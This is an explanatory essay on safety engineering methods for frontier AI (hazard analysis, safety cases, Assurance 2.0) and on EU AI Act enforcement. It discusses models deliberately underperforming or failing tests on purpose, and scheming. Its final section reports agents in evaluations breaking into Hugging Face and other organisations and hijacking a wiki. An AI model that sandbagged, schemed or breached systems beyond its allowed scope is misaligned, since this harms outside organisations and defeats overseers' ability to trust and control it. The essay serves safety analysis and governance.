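Suppose an online shop lets a coding agent change the live database that holds its customers' orders. An engineer gives the agent tasks, the agent sends commands to the database, and the database replies. A separate program makes a backup at two o'clock every morning.

The loss to prevent is that customers' orders disappear permanently. The hazard is that orders are missing from the live database and no backup contains them. The constraint is that an order may be removed from the live database only if a usable backup contains it. The table applies the four questions from the third stage to one command, "delete these records".

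| Question | Unsafe action | Possible cause | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if the agent doesn't give the command? | None, since the orders stay where they are | – | – |
| What if it gives the command in the wrong circumstances? | It deletes live orders, taking them for test data | One password opens both the test database and the live one, and their replies look the same | The agent's usual password must not allow it to delete live orders |
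| What if the timing or order is wrong? | It deletes an old table before a new one holds all the orders | The copying program replies "OK" when it starts, and the agent takes this to mean it has finished | The database must refuse the deletion until the two tables match |
| What if it goes on too long? | A clean-up of cancelled orders continues into current ones | During a long task, the agent loses track of the cut-off date | The database must stop after a set number of deletions and wait for the engineer |

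If the agent deletes live orders at five in the afternoon, when the latest backup is 15 hours old, the shop loses every order placed since then, even if the engineer notices at once. The analysis therefore also adds a requirement for the backup program, such as making a fresh copy before any large deletion.

The engineer's approval is also a command, and the same questions apply to it. An engineer who gets 60 requests a day, each reading only "Run clean-up script?", will eventually approve a bad one. The request would have to show which database the script will change and how many records it will delete.

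A model far below every capability threshold could destroy the orders in this example, and so could a well-behaved one, because the causes are a shared password and an ambiguous reply. The requirements also help against a model that tries to cause harm, as long as the database enforces them and the agent can't change the database's rules.

### A limit on risk, in numbers

Once engineers have found a hazard, they need to decide whether it is small enough to live with. In many industries, they use a risk matrix, a grid with the severity of an accident on one side and its expected frequency on the other. This one, with invented limits, might suit a chemical plant:

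| Worst effect | More than once in 100 years | Once in 100 to 10,000 years | Once in 10,000 to 1 million years | Less than once in 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | Reduce | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| One death | Stop | Reduce | Accept | Accept |
| Many deaths | Stop | Stop | Reduce | Accept |

Suppose a tank overflows if its level gauge and a separate cut-off switch both fail. The plant's owner has records of 1,000 similar gauges over ten years, in which 200 failed, so the failure rate is 0.02 a year. In tests, the switch fails one time in 100. The tank should then overflow about once in 5,000 years. If one overflow in ten would cause an explosion that kills many people, the explosion should happen about once in 50,000 years, which falls under "Reduce" on the grid. A second, truly independent switch would lower the explosion rate to once in 5 million years, which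 is acceptable.

The boxes are crude, since they treat once in 11,000 years the same as once in 900,000 years. But the limits predate the calculation, and an inspector can dispute the gauge's failure rate.

A capability threshold specifies much less. OpenAI's includes a severity (thousands of deaths) and an ability (helping a novice make a weapon), but no frequency. When a model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards until it judges the risk "sufficiently" low. Stelling and colleagues would like companies to state a risk limit, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Each company would then pair a level of ability with a measured strength of safeguards, and explain why the two together keep the risk below its limit. None of the twelve companies does this. xAI comes closest on severity, specifying more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage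 from certain kinds of misuse, but it doesn't state an acceptable probability for such an event.

An invented example shows why they find it hard. A lab decides to accept a 1 in 10,000 annual chance that its model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. It guesses that 1,000 people a year will seek such help, and that one in 10,000 would succeed if the model helped them freely. Without safeguards, the lab would therefore expect 0.1 attacks a year, so to stay within its limit, its safeguards can let through only one person in 1,000.

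Both guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If there are only 100 such people and each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the safeguards can let through one in ten and still meet the limit. If there are 10,000 and each has a one in 1,000 chance, the safeguards can let through only one in 100,000. Measuring the safeguards, however carefully, won't tell the lab which of these standards it has to meet.

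The chemical plant avoids this problem because it has records of 1,000 gauge failures. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused with AI, and waiting for one would be unacceptable. If models of a certain ability had been in use for three years without such an attack, the 3/*n* rule would show only that attacks happen no more than about once a year. Labs also replace their models every few months, so much of the record would describe models no longer in use. Unlike gauges, attackers also respond to safeguards.

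### Neglected basics or missing knowledge?

To people who come from risk management, much of this looks like neglect of basic practice. Mylius argues that without a systematic search for hazards, nobody can be highly confident that a company has found every significant risk. Most of the twelve companies don't explain why they leave out certain risks. Bloomfield and Rushby had made a similar complaint about how AI companies chose their worst cases. The governance scores support this view best. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior risk officer was zero. Banks and nuclear operators have had such arrangements for decades, and a company can appoint an auditor without new scientific research.

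G42, an Emirati company, has promised both a risk committee and yearly outside audits, so such commitments are possible. But it is a weak example because it doesn't build the most capable models, so it has less to lose by promising a lot, and because SaferAI helped write its framework.

The opposing view is that these methods require knowledge that nobody has yet. An engineer can fill in a risk matrix because earlier engineers counted failures, and can list the functions of a brake because someone designed them. A lab that published a precise probability today would be guessing, and people might trust the number too much. Even aviation leaves software out of its one-in-a-billion target. Firm commitments made too early can also distort a company's work, as Anthropic found with its three-month testing deadline.

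Stelling and colleagues accept part of this, suggesting that the gap in governance probably exists because companies haven't adopted mature practices, while in risk analysis such practices may not exist yet. Their hypothetical best company scores 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis, which fits that explanation.

The argument from ignorance can go too far, though. Cohere left out radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that act or copy themselves without human control, because it considered the research on them immature. An engineer would normally treat immature research as a reason to investigate. Uncertain numbers can also be useful, because outsiders can correct them in a way they can't correct a phrase like "sufficiently minimised". The lab in the invented example doesn't know how many people will seek help with an attack, but once it writes down 1,000, a police force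 or an intelligence agency can tell it that the figure looks wrong.

A lack of failure rates also doesn't justify leaving out hazard analysis, because STPA doesn't use them. It requires people who know who can give which command and what they see when they give it, and a lab has those people. It doesn't have to take much work either. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to analyze the reliability of the company's services. They found defects that, if caught early, would probably not have led to at least four major incidents.

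## Safety cases: what AI researchers borrowed and what safety engineers dispute

Engineers use methods such as STPA to find hazards, and safety cases to argue that they have dealt with them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. AI researchers have borrowed this practice more openly than any other safety engineering practice. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have drawn on it in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started a research programme on it in 2024. Some safety engineers think AI researchers have left out the most important parts.

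### Claims, arguments and evidence

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. British regulations of 1992 require them for offshore oil and gas installations, and the method has also spread to railways, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

A safety case suits regulators who set goals and leave the methods open. An aircraft maker following DO-178C works through a list of objectives that a committee wrote. By contrast, a nuclear plant operator writing a safety case has to work out what could go wrong at its own plant and convince the regulator that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". This means the operator keeps reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the improvement. The operator starts the case during design and keeps it up to date until the plant closes.

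Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, and one common notation is Claims Arguments Evidence. The claim at the top is too broad to test, so they break it down. For software that reads chest X-rays, they might split "the software is safe" into "it misses few collapsed lungs" and "it raises few false alarms". They might then replace the first claim with one they can measure, such as "it caught at least 365 of 400 collapsed lungs in a locked test". Each step depends on a further claim. The split works only if the software can't do harm in a third way, and the replacement works only if the test images resemble those of the hospital's patients. A doubt that could invalidate a step, such as a hospital buying a new type of scanner, is called a defeater.

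The other common notation, Goal Structuring Notation, is similar but has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

### The loss of a Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a fire destroyed an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review* (2009) by Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry. The work took four years, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, and cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

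Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. But the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. They missed risks introduced by modifications, including one made for air-to-air refuelling.

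Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence than it seemed. If a hypothetical fleet flew 10,000 hours a year for 30 years without such a fire, we could conclude from the 3/*n* rule only that fires happen no more than about once in 100,000 hours. The record would also be weak evidence about the aircraft after a modification.

Haddon-Cave recommended a new approach to safety cases rather than their abolition. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including that one. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, described the purpose of safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

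### Two proposals for AI in 2024

The idea came to frontier AI in 2024 through two papers, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen) and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues). Both cited the method's use in other industries as a reason to adopt it.

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four arguments a developer could make:

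- **Inability:** the model couldn't do serious harm even with no safeguards.
- **Control:** the model couldn't do serious harm with the existing safeguards in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could do harm but consistently behaves well.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned trust judge the model to be safe.

Buhl and colleagues sketched an early safety case based on inability. It lists several dangerous abilities as "red lines" and gives evidence that the model has crossed none of them. They offered it only as an illustration and did not claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for near-future models.

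Inability is the easiest of the four to argue, because the developer doesn't have to show anything about the model's motives or the strength of its safeguards.

### A template: the model can't give serious help with cyberattacks

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) at GovAI and AISI work out an inability argument in detail. They start from the claim that releasing a given model would pose no unacceptable cyber risk. They don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical limit reliably.

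Goemans and colleagues first divide cyberattacks into familiar and novel kinds. For the familiar kinds, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. It concentrates on the easiest attacks, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. In their example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model would not make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up.

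Nobody can test this on a real power grid, so the developer uses "capture the flag" exercises as proxy tasks. In these, the player must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. To set the pass marks, the developer measures how well people at each skill level do with only an internet search. It then tests the model, either as an assistant to a person or as an agent working largely by itself.

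The table gives the main claims below the top one, with the doubts that Goemans and colleagues raise about each.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk models include the easiest familiar attacks | Earlier research and outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| The developer will deal with novel attacks in time | Monitoring, and plans for revising the case and withdrawing the model | Harm comes too fast, or the company is reluctant to withdraw a product |
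| A model that fails the proxy tasks couldn't help with the real attack | Experiments with people of known skill | Testers choose tasks the model is bad at, or several modest skills add up to a dangerous one |
| The model doesn't raise a non-expert to apprentice level on the tasks | Test scores and independent review | The people in the test are less skilled or less determined than real attackers |
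| Testers drew out the model's full ability | Records of the tools, prompts and extra training they tried | Attackers have better techniques or better data |
| The model did not do badly on purpose | Extra training on examples of success | The extra training fails to bring out a hidden ability |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that apprentices solve 14 of 40 tasks and non-experts working with the model solve 9. The claim that the non-experts score lower than the apprentices holds. The testers then connect the model to better tools, and the non-experts solve 16. The claim now fails, although the model hasn't changed. If the developer had stopped after the first test, its argument would have seemed sound but its conclusion would have been false.

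The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach probabilities. If a developer were 95% sure of each of the six claims, and the doubts were independent, it could be only about 74% sure that all six were true. To be 99.9% sure of all six, it would need to be more than 99.98% sure of each. If any claim is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, although the model may still be safe.

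Parts of the template are out of date. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called deliberate underperformance hypothetical and attacks by a model acting alone speculative. In tests since then, OpenAI's models have carried out attacks on their own and have deliberately underperformed, though testers had told them to underperform. OpenAI can't argue that a model it rates Critical in cybersecurity is unable to help attackers.

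Inability arguments had already become hard to make in biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. Developers in this position have to argue that their safeguards work, which is harder. They can still argue inability for capabilities the model lacks, as Anthropic did for its higher biology threshold with Mythos 5.1.

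### The critique from York

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, where researchers have studied safety cases for decades. They mainly object that AI researchers write the case too late, when the model is finished. The Nimrod's safety case shows the danger, since the people who wrote it were also justifying an existing aircraft that they expected to be safe.

AISI researchers have suggested separate cases for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case". Feakins and colleagues object that decisions at one stage affect the others, so someone has to examine the stages together. They also disagree with a suggestion that arguments about a company's organisation and training are relevant mainly to less capable systems, because they think a more capable and less understood model needs a safer organisation around it. The Hugging Face break-in supports their view, because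 it exposed a gap in what OpenAI had chosen to monitor.

They also found a flaw in the cyber template. Its claim about novel attacks rests directly on three pieces of evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The evidence shows that the developer would watch for new attacks and respond to them, but not that the model is unable to help invent one or that the response would be fast enough.

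A third criticism concerns what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, which they define as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal in a model becomes a hazard only once it could do that much damage, and who would decide. A traditional safety engineer would enter the problem in a hazard log as soon as anyone noticed it, rate the risk and assign someone to deal with it. Goemans and colleagues suggest using STPA or a similar method to check that the case covers every major kind of risk, but they don't carry out such an analysis.

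The York researchers' objection to mixing safety with security is less convincing. They think a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers, but Bloomfield and Rushby, who are also safety engineers, want to combine the two fields. They describe safety as the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security as the harm its surroundings may do to the system, and cite British government guidance with the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe". An attacker may get past a frontier model's safeguards and then hurt other people with the model's help. If separate teams wrote the safety and security cases, each might leave this hazard to the other.

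### Their alternative, for one hazard

Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case for two hazards, one of which is a model giving users dangerous material about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their argument covers the model's whole life cycle.

| Stage | What the developer does | Evidence in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Removes weapons-related material from the training data | Fewer harmful answers than from earlier models |
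| Development | Trains the model not to pass on what it has still learned | Fewer harmful answers, and resistance to known tricks |
| Deployment | Gives the model written rules to follow | The hours that skilled testers need to get past them |
| Deployment | Checks who users are and limits who can retrain the model | Records of who has access |
| After release | Monitors the model's answers | The share of harmful answers that monitoring catches |

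At each stage, the developer asks what risk remains. It can't remove every dangerous fact from such a large training set, so it also trains the model on people's ratings of its answers. This doesn't always work either, so the developer trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects. For example, training on people's ratings can make a model more likely to flatter its users.

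The sketch leaves open how much evidence is enough. Every measurement in it is a placeholder, written as "X%". The developer would get most of these figures by testing the finished model, and the York researchers criticise others for relying on such testing.

Filtering the training data does make the tests more informative, though. If a model fails a biology test and the developer can show that it removed the relevant material before training, the model is more likely to really lack the knowledge.

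### What a lab can know before training

AI developers can reply that they don't know what a model can do until they have trained it. This is a good reason not to expect a complete safety case at the start, but a lab could still begin one. It already knows the hazards of its previous model. Before training the next one, it could record how it will select the data, which abilities it expects and what test results would make it stop. It could add new hazards as it finds them in testing. Engineers who use AMLAS already build up their evidence in stages.

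The early stages can contribute more against some hazards than others. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data looks promising and may be better at preventing complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But developers can't be sure they have removed everything they meant to, and researchers don't fully understand how particular data lead to particular abilities.

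Filtering training data is less practical for cyberattacks, because customers pay for the same coding skills that attackers want. A lab could make a reasonable through-life safety case for biology that relies partly on filtering. For cybersecurity, it would have to rely mostly on safeguards, monitoring and limits on access.

### When everyday methods are not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they doubt that AI companies' evidence could support a strong one. They think random testing, attacks by skilled testers and similar checks provide "very low confidence". That may be enough for an everyday product, but a critical system may have to be thousands or millions of times more reliable. To achieve this, engineers have to design and justify the system differently, not just apply everyday methods more carefully.

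One way is to put protection outside the model. Bloomfield and Rushby say that reducing a model's risks by adjusting the model itself is like "the fox guarding the henhouse". They prefer a guard, a separate, simpler program that checks the model's actions and that engineers can examine thoroughly. The database that refused to delete too many of the online shop's orders would be an example.

They also prefer arguments from design to arguments from probability. For example, a nuclear power station can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. This is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion like that is very unlikely. Similarly, "the agent's password can't delete live orders" is a stronger argument than "the agent deleted no live orders in 1,000 tests".

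Guards work best where engineers can define the forbidden action precisely. No simple program can recognise every dangerous answer about biology, so labs screen for such answers with classifiers, which are also trained models and have some of the same weaknesses as the models they screen.

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter method for building safety cases. It allows only five kinds of step in an argument, and the claims below each step should normally be enough to prove the one above. Whoever writes the case must look for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) and either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Reviewers may also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. A case is finished only when no credible new information would change its conclusion. The cyber template would not pass, because Goemans and colleagues leave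 several of their own doubts unanswered.

Assurance 2.0 also asks how much each piece of evidence should change anyone's mind. One measure compares how likely the evidence *E* would be if the claim *C* were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

log [ P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) ]

Suppose the claim is that a model can't help with cyberattacks, and the evidence is that it failed a test. A model that can't help would fail the test 99% of the time. How strongly the result supports the claim depends on how often a model that can help would also fail. These figures are invented, and the last column assumes that the assessor started with even odds.

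| If the model were capable | Chance that it would still fail | Ratio | Confidence that it can't help, after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough testers would probably discover this | 5% | 19.8 | 95% |
| Hurried testers might miss it | 30% | 3.3 | 77% |
| It would recognise the test and fail on purpose | 99% | 1 | 50% |

In the last row, the logarithm of the ratio is zero, so the assessor learns nothing from the test, even though the model's score is the same as in the first row.

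### Google DeepMind's case and its reviewers

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that covers only scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the model's developers did not intend. It argues that the model can't cause severe harm this way. According to the company, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation to do so. The company tested Gemini for both abilities and concluded that they were insufficient.

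Six external reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining this argument using Assurance 2.0. They came from SaferAI, a governance taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, and City St George's, University of London, where Bloomfield works. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), the reviewers praise the company for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests.

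They also found basic information missing. The company had not defined "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether the case covered the model alone or also the tools and memory around it. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It gave no expiry date, although developers want future models to understand their situation better because that makes the models more useful.

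The reviewers' most serious objection is to Google DeepMind's assumption that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight already stops all but the most skilled employees from causing such harm. The reviewers give two counterexamples in which nobody at the company was hiding anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

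Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion limit, but CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, which is enough to undermine the assumption. If an honest mistake can get through ordinary controls and do this much damage, a harmful change by a model might also get through without much stealth.

The review also shows the limits of Assurance 2.0. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence mathematically found that the exercise helped their own thinking, but they did not find the resulting numbers useful. The review took about four person-months and covered one danger from one model, yet the team still could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the case when deciding to release Gemini or had written it only as research.

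### Does arguing for safety harm judgement?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that labs should concentrate on risk reports instead. He warns that people who set out to show that a model is safe will judge the evidence less well. He expects the effect to be worse in an AI company, which would probably carry on even if it couldn't make a good case, and would want the case to reflect well on it.

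Greenblatt would prefer a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, employees' views of the danger and questions that the evidence can't settle. Outside experts without a financial interest would review it, check what the company had removed from the public version and ask for more information if needed. The report would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

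Greenblatt responds to the objection that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a company that can't show its system is safe seems to have a reason to stop. Without that burden, a lack of strong evidence of danger could be taken as permission to continue, even when evidence is scarce and companies control most of it. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but he expects them to respond by writing bad safety cases and doubts that exposing a bad case would be enough to make anyone act. He still wants companies to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and suggests including a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

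The Nimrod inquiry supports part of Greenblatt's argument, since it found that people who assumed the aircraft was safe produced a document that confirmed their assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in assurance, and designed the search for defeaters to counter them. Waymo uses separate authors for its safety case for the same reason. Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt is describing a badly made safety case, because a good one collects evidence about risk throughout development.

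Calling the document a risk report may not help much either. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay doubted that the new title alone would lead researchers to write more about extreme dangers. Anthropic's reports partly support this doubt. They disclose incidents and gaps, as Greenblatt wanted, but the August 2026 report also argues at length that the risk from misaligned models is low. METR's criticism of the February report suggests that informed outside reviewers do more than a new title to correct a biased argument.

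### Safety cases by late 2026

Anthropic's risk reports and Google DeepMind's case for Gemini are the closest frontier labs have come to publishing full safety cases. Anthropic's reports are broader and more recent, and METR has reviewed parts of them with some access to private information. Google DeepMind's case has a clearer structure but covers only one danger. Neither company has published the kind of case the York researchers would like, which would follow a model from design to retirement and cover all its serious hazards.

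Companies that build products on these models need safety cases too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot maker that wants an AI agent to write the software for robots that work alongside people. The robot maker knows its factories, customers and hazards, which a lab does not. But it doesn't know how the lab trained the model or what the lab's tests found, so it would need the lab to supply a safety case for the model as a component. Barrett and colleagues found that, as of August 2026, frontier developers did not make such cases available to their customers.

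## The EU AI Act and the question of who can stop a release

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, would apply different rules to the robot maker that Barrett and colleagues imagined and to the lab that supplies its model. If the robot maker used AI to halt a robot when a worker came too close, it would have to show that this safety function met legal requirements before selling the robot. The lab has to assess its model's risks and report on them, but it can release the model without anyone's approval.

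### Rules for products that contain AI

The stricter part of the Act covers high-risk AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products that already need an outside assessment, such as lifts and many medical devices. Others stand alone and help with sensitive decisions, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep records, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The system then goes through a conformity assessment. Providers of most stand-alone systems carry this out themselves, but many products also need to be assessed by a notified body, a testing organisation that a national government has designated.

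An "appropriate" level of accuracy is a vague requirement, so harmonised standards supply the details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these at the European Commission's request. If a company follows one, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The standards are late. The Commission moved their deadline from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that, as an exceptional measure, the bodies can skip the final vote if a draft gets a positive result at the consultation stage, and leave any comments for the next edition. On July 12, 2026, they adopted a standard on quality management, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system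 for EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a standard creates the legal presumption only after the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, so it doesn't set a limit on how many collapsed lungs X-ray software may miss.

Lawmakers gave the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postpones them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products. It took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the duties were due to start. The EU can already fine the developer of a frontier model, but it can't yet enforce the high-risk requirements against a company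 whose software screens job applicants.

The Act applies to aviation indirectly. Its high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components (wording reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The aviation authorities keep their own procedures, and EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 is the first step in carrying the requirements over into aviation rules. The maker of a cruise adviser would therefore apply to EASA, not to a separate AI authority. The omnibus moves machinery, including industrial robots, to a similar arrangement. Medical devices stay directly under the Act, though the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where device law already covers them equally well.

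### Why models have separate rules

A conformity assessment depends on what the provider intends the system to do. Under the omnibus, for example, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. An assessor can ask whether a system that reads X-rays is accurate enough to find collapsed lungs. For a general-purpose model, the assessor would first need to know which uses it has to be accurate enough for, and the developer couldn't give a complete list.

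The Commission's original proposal, from 2021, regulated AI by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament was still working on its version, and in June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for model developers. That autumn France, Germany and Italy objected and asked for self-regulation through codes of conduct. France and Germany both had promising AI companies to protect. The compromise put binding duties in the law and left most of the detail to a code of practice.

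Even if the three governments had agreed to conformity assessment, nobody would have been ready to carry it out, because there was no harmonised standard for a frontier model and notified bodies had little experience of testing one. The reasons for not requiring it were therefore partly technical, but a shortage of qualified assessors and the wish to protect local companies also mattered.

Both parts of the law can apply to one product. If a lab builds a high-risk system on its own model and that system needs an outside assessment, the omnibus makes the Commission responsible for the assessment before sale. A lab selling face-recognition software might therefore need the Commission's approval for the software, though it would not need approval for the underlying model.

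### What a lab has to tell the Commission

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

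The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how a developer can meet these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. The Code's safety and security chapter requires each signatory to have a safety framework and write a report for each model. The report describes the model's abilities, the tests, the safeguards and why the developer considers the risk acceptable. Its content resembles that of Anthropic's risk reports, but it goes to a public authority, which should receive it without commercial redactions.

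The developer must normally submit the model report by the time it releases the model. A developer working in good faith to finish the report can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days. Officials may therefore receive the full argument for the model's safety after the public has started using it.

The Code also requires evaluation by qualified outsiders unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Following the Code helps a developer show that it complies with the Act, but the omnibus confirms that, unlike a harmonised standard, the Code creates no legal presumption of conformity.

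### Powers that begin after release

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The AI Office usually starts with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and demand access to the model and its source code. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the detailed procedures, which took effect on August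 10 and include the company's right to respond to preliminary findings.

A lawyer told The Next Web that a company can also be fined for blocking an evaluation, regardless of what the evaluation would have found. Before August, the Commission had to rely on companies' consent. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. According to the privacy association IAPP, Anthropic turned down an invitation during those months to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice.

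These are strong powers, but a model stays on sale until the Commission acts, whereas an aircraft can't enter service until the FAA approves it. A slow review therefore delays an aircraft maker but not an AI company. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.2 less than ten weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, so a three-month evaluation, including time for the company to respond, could easily end with a finding about a model that had already been replaced. The arrangement is closer to the American system of self-certification and recalls for cars than to aircraft certification.

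### Agents that reached other organisations' systems

The first serious test of these powers concerns incidents that occurred while AI companies were testing their models. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents responsible were its own and came from an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). On July 31, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). On September 18, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports all three companies' disclosures.

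Earlier, in May, OpenAI's models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the Act required. In another case that began in the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this in September and filed a report, but the Commission wouldn't say when it was filed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the Act requires developers to report "without undue delay".

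By July 31, the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, Reuters reported (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Its first round of requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. On October 9, the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission). If a majority of the panel formally warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can then use its powers to evaluate models and request measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

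On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were "currently assessing the replies". The Commission has therefore not accused either company of breaking the law.

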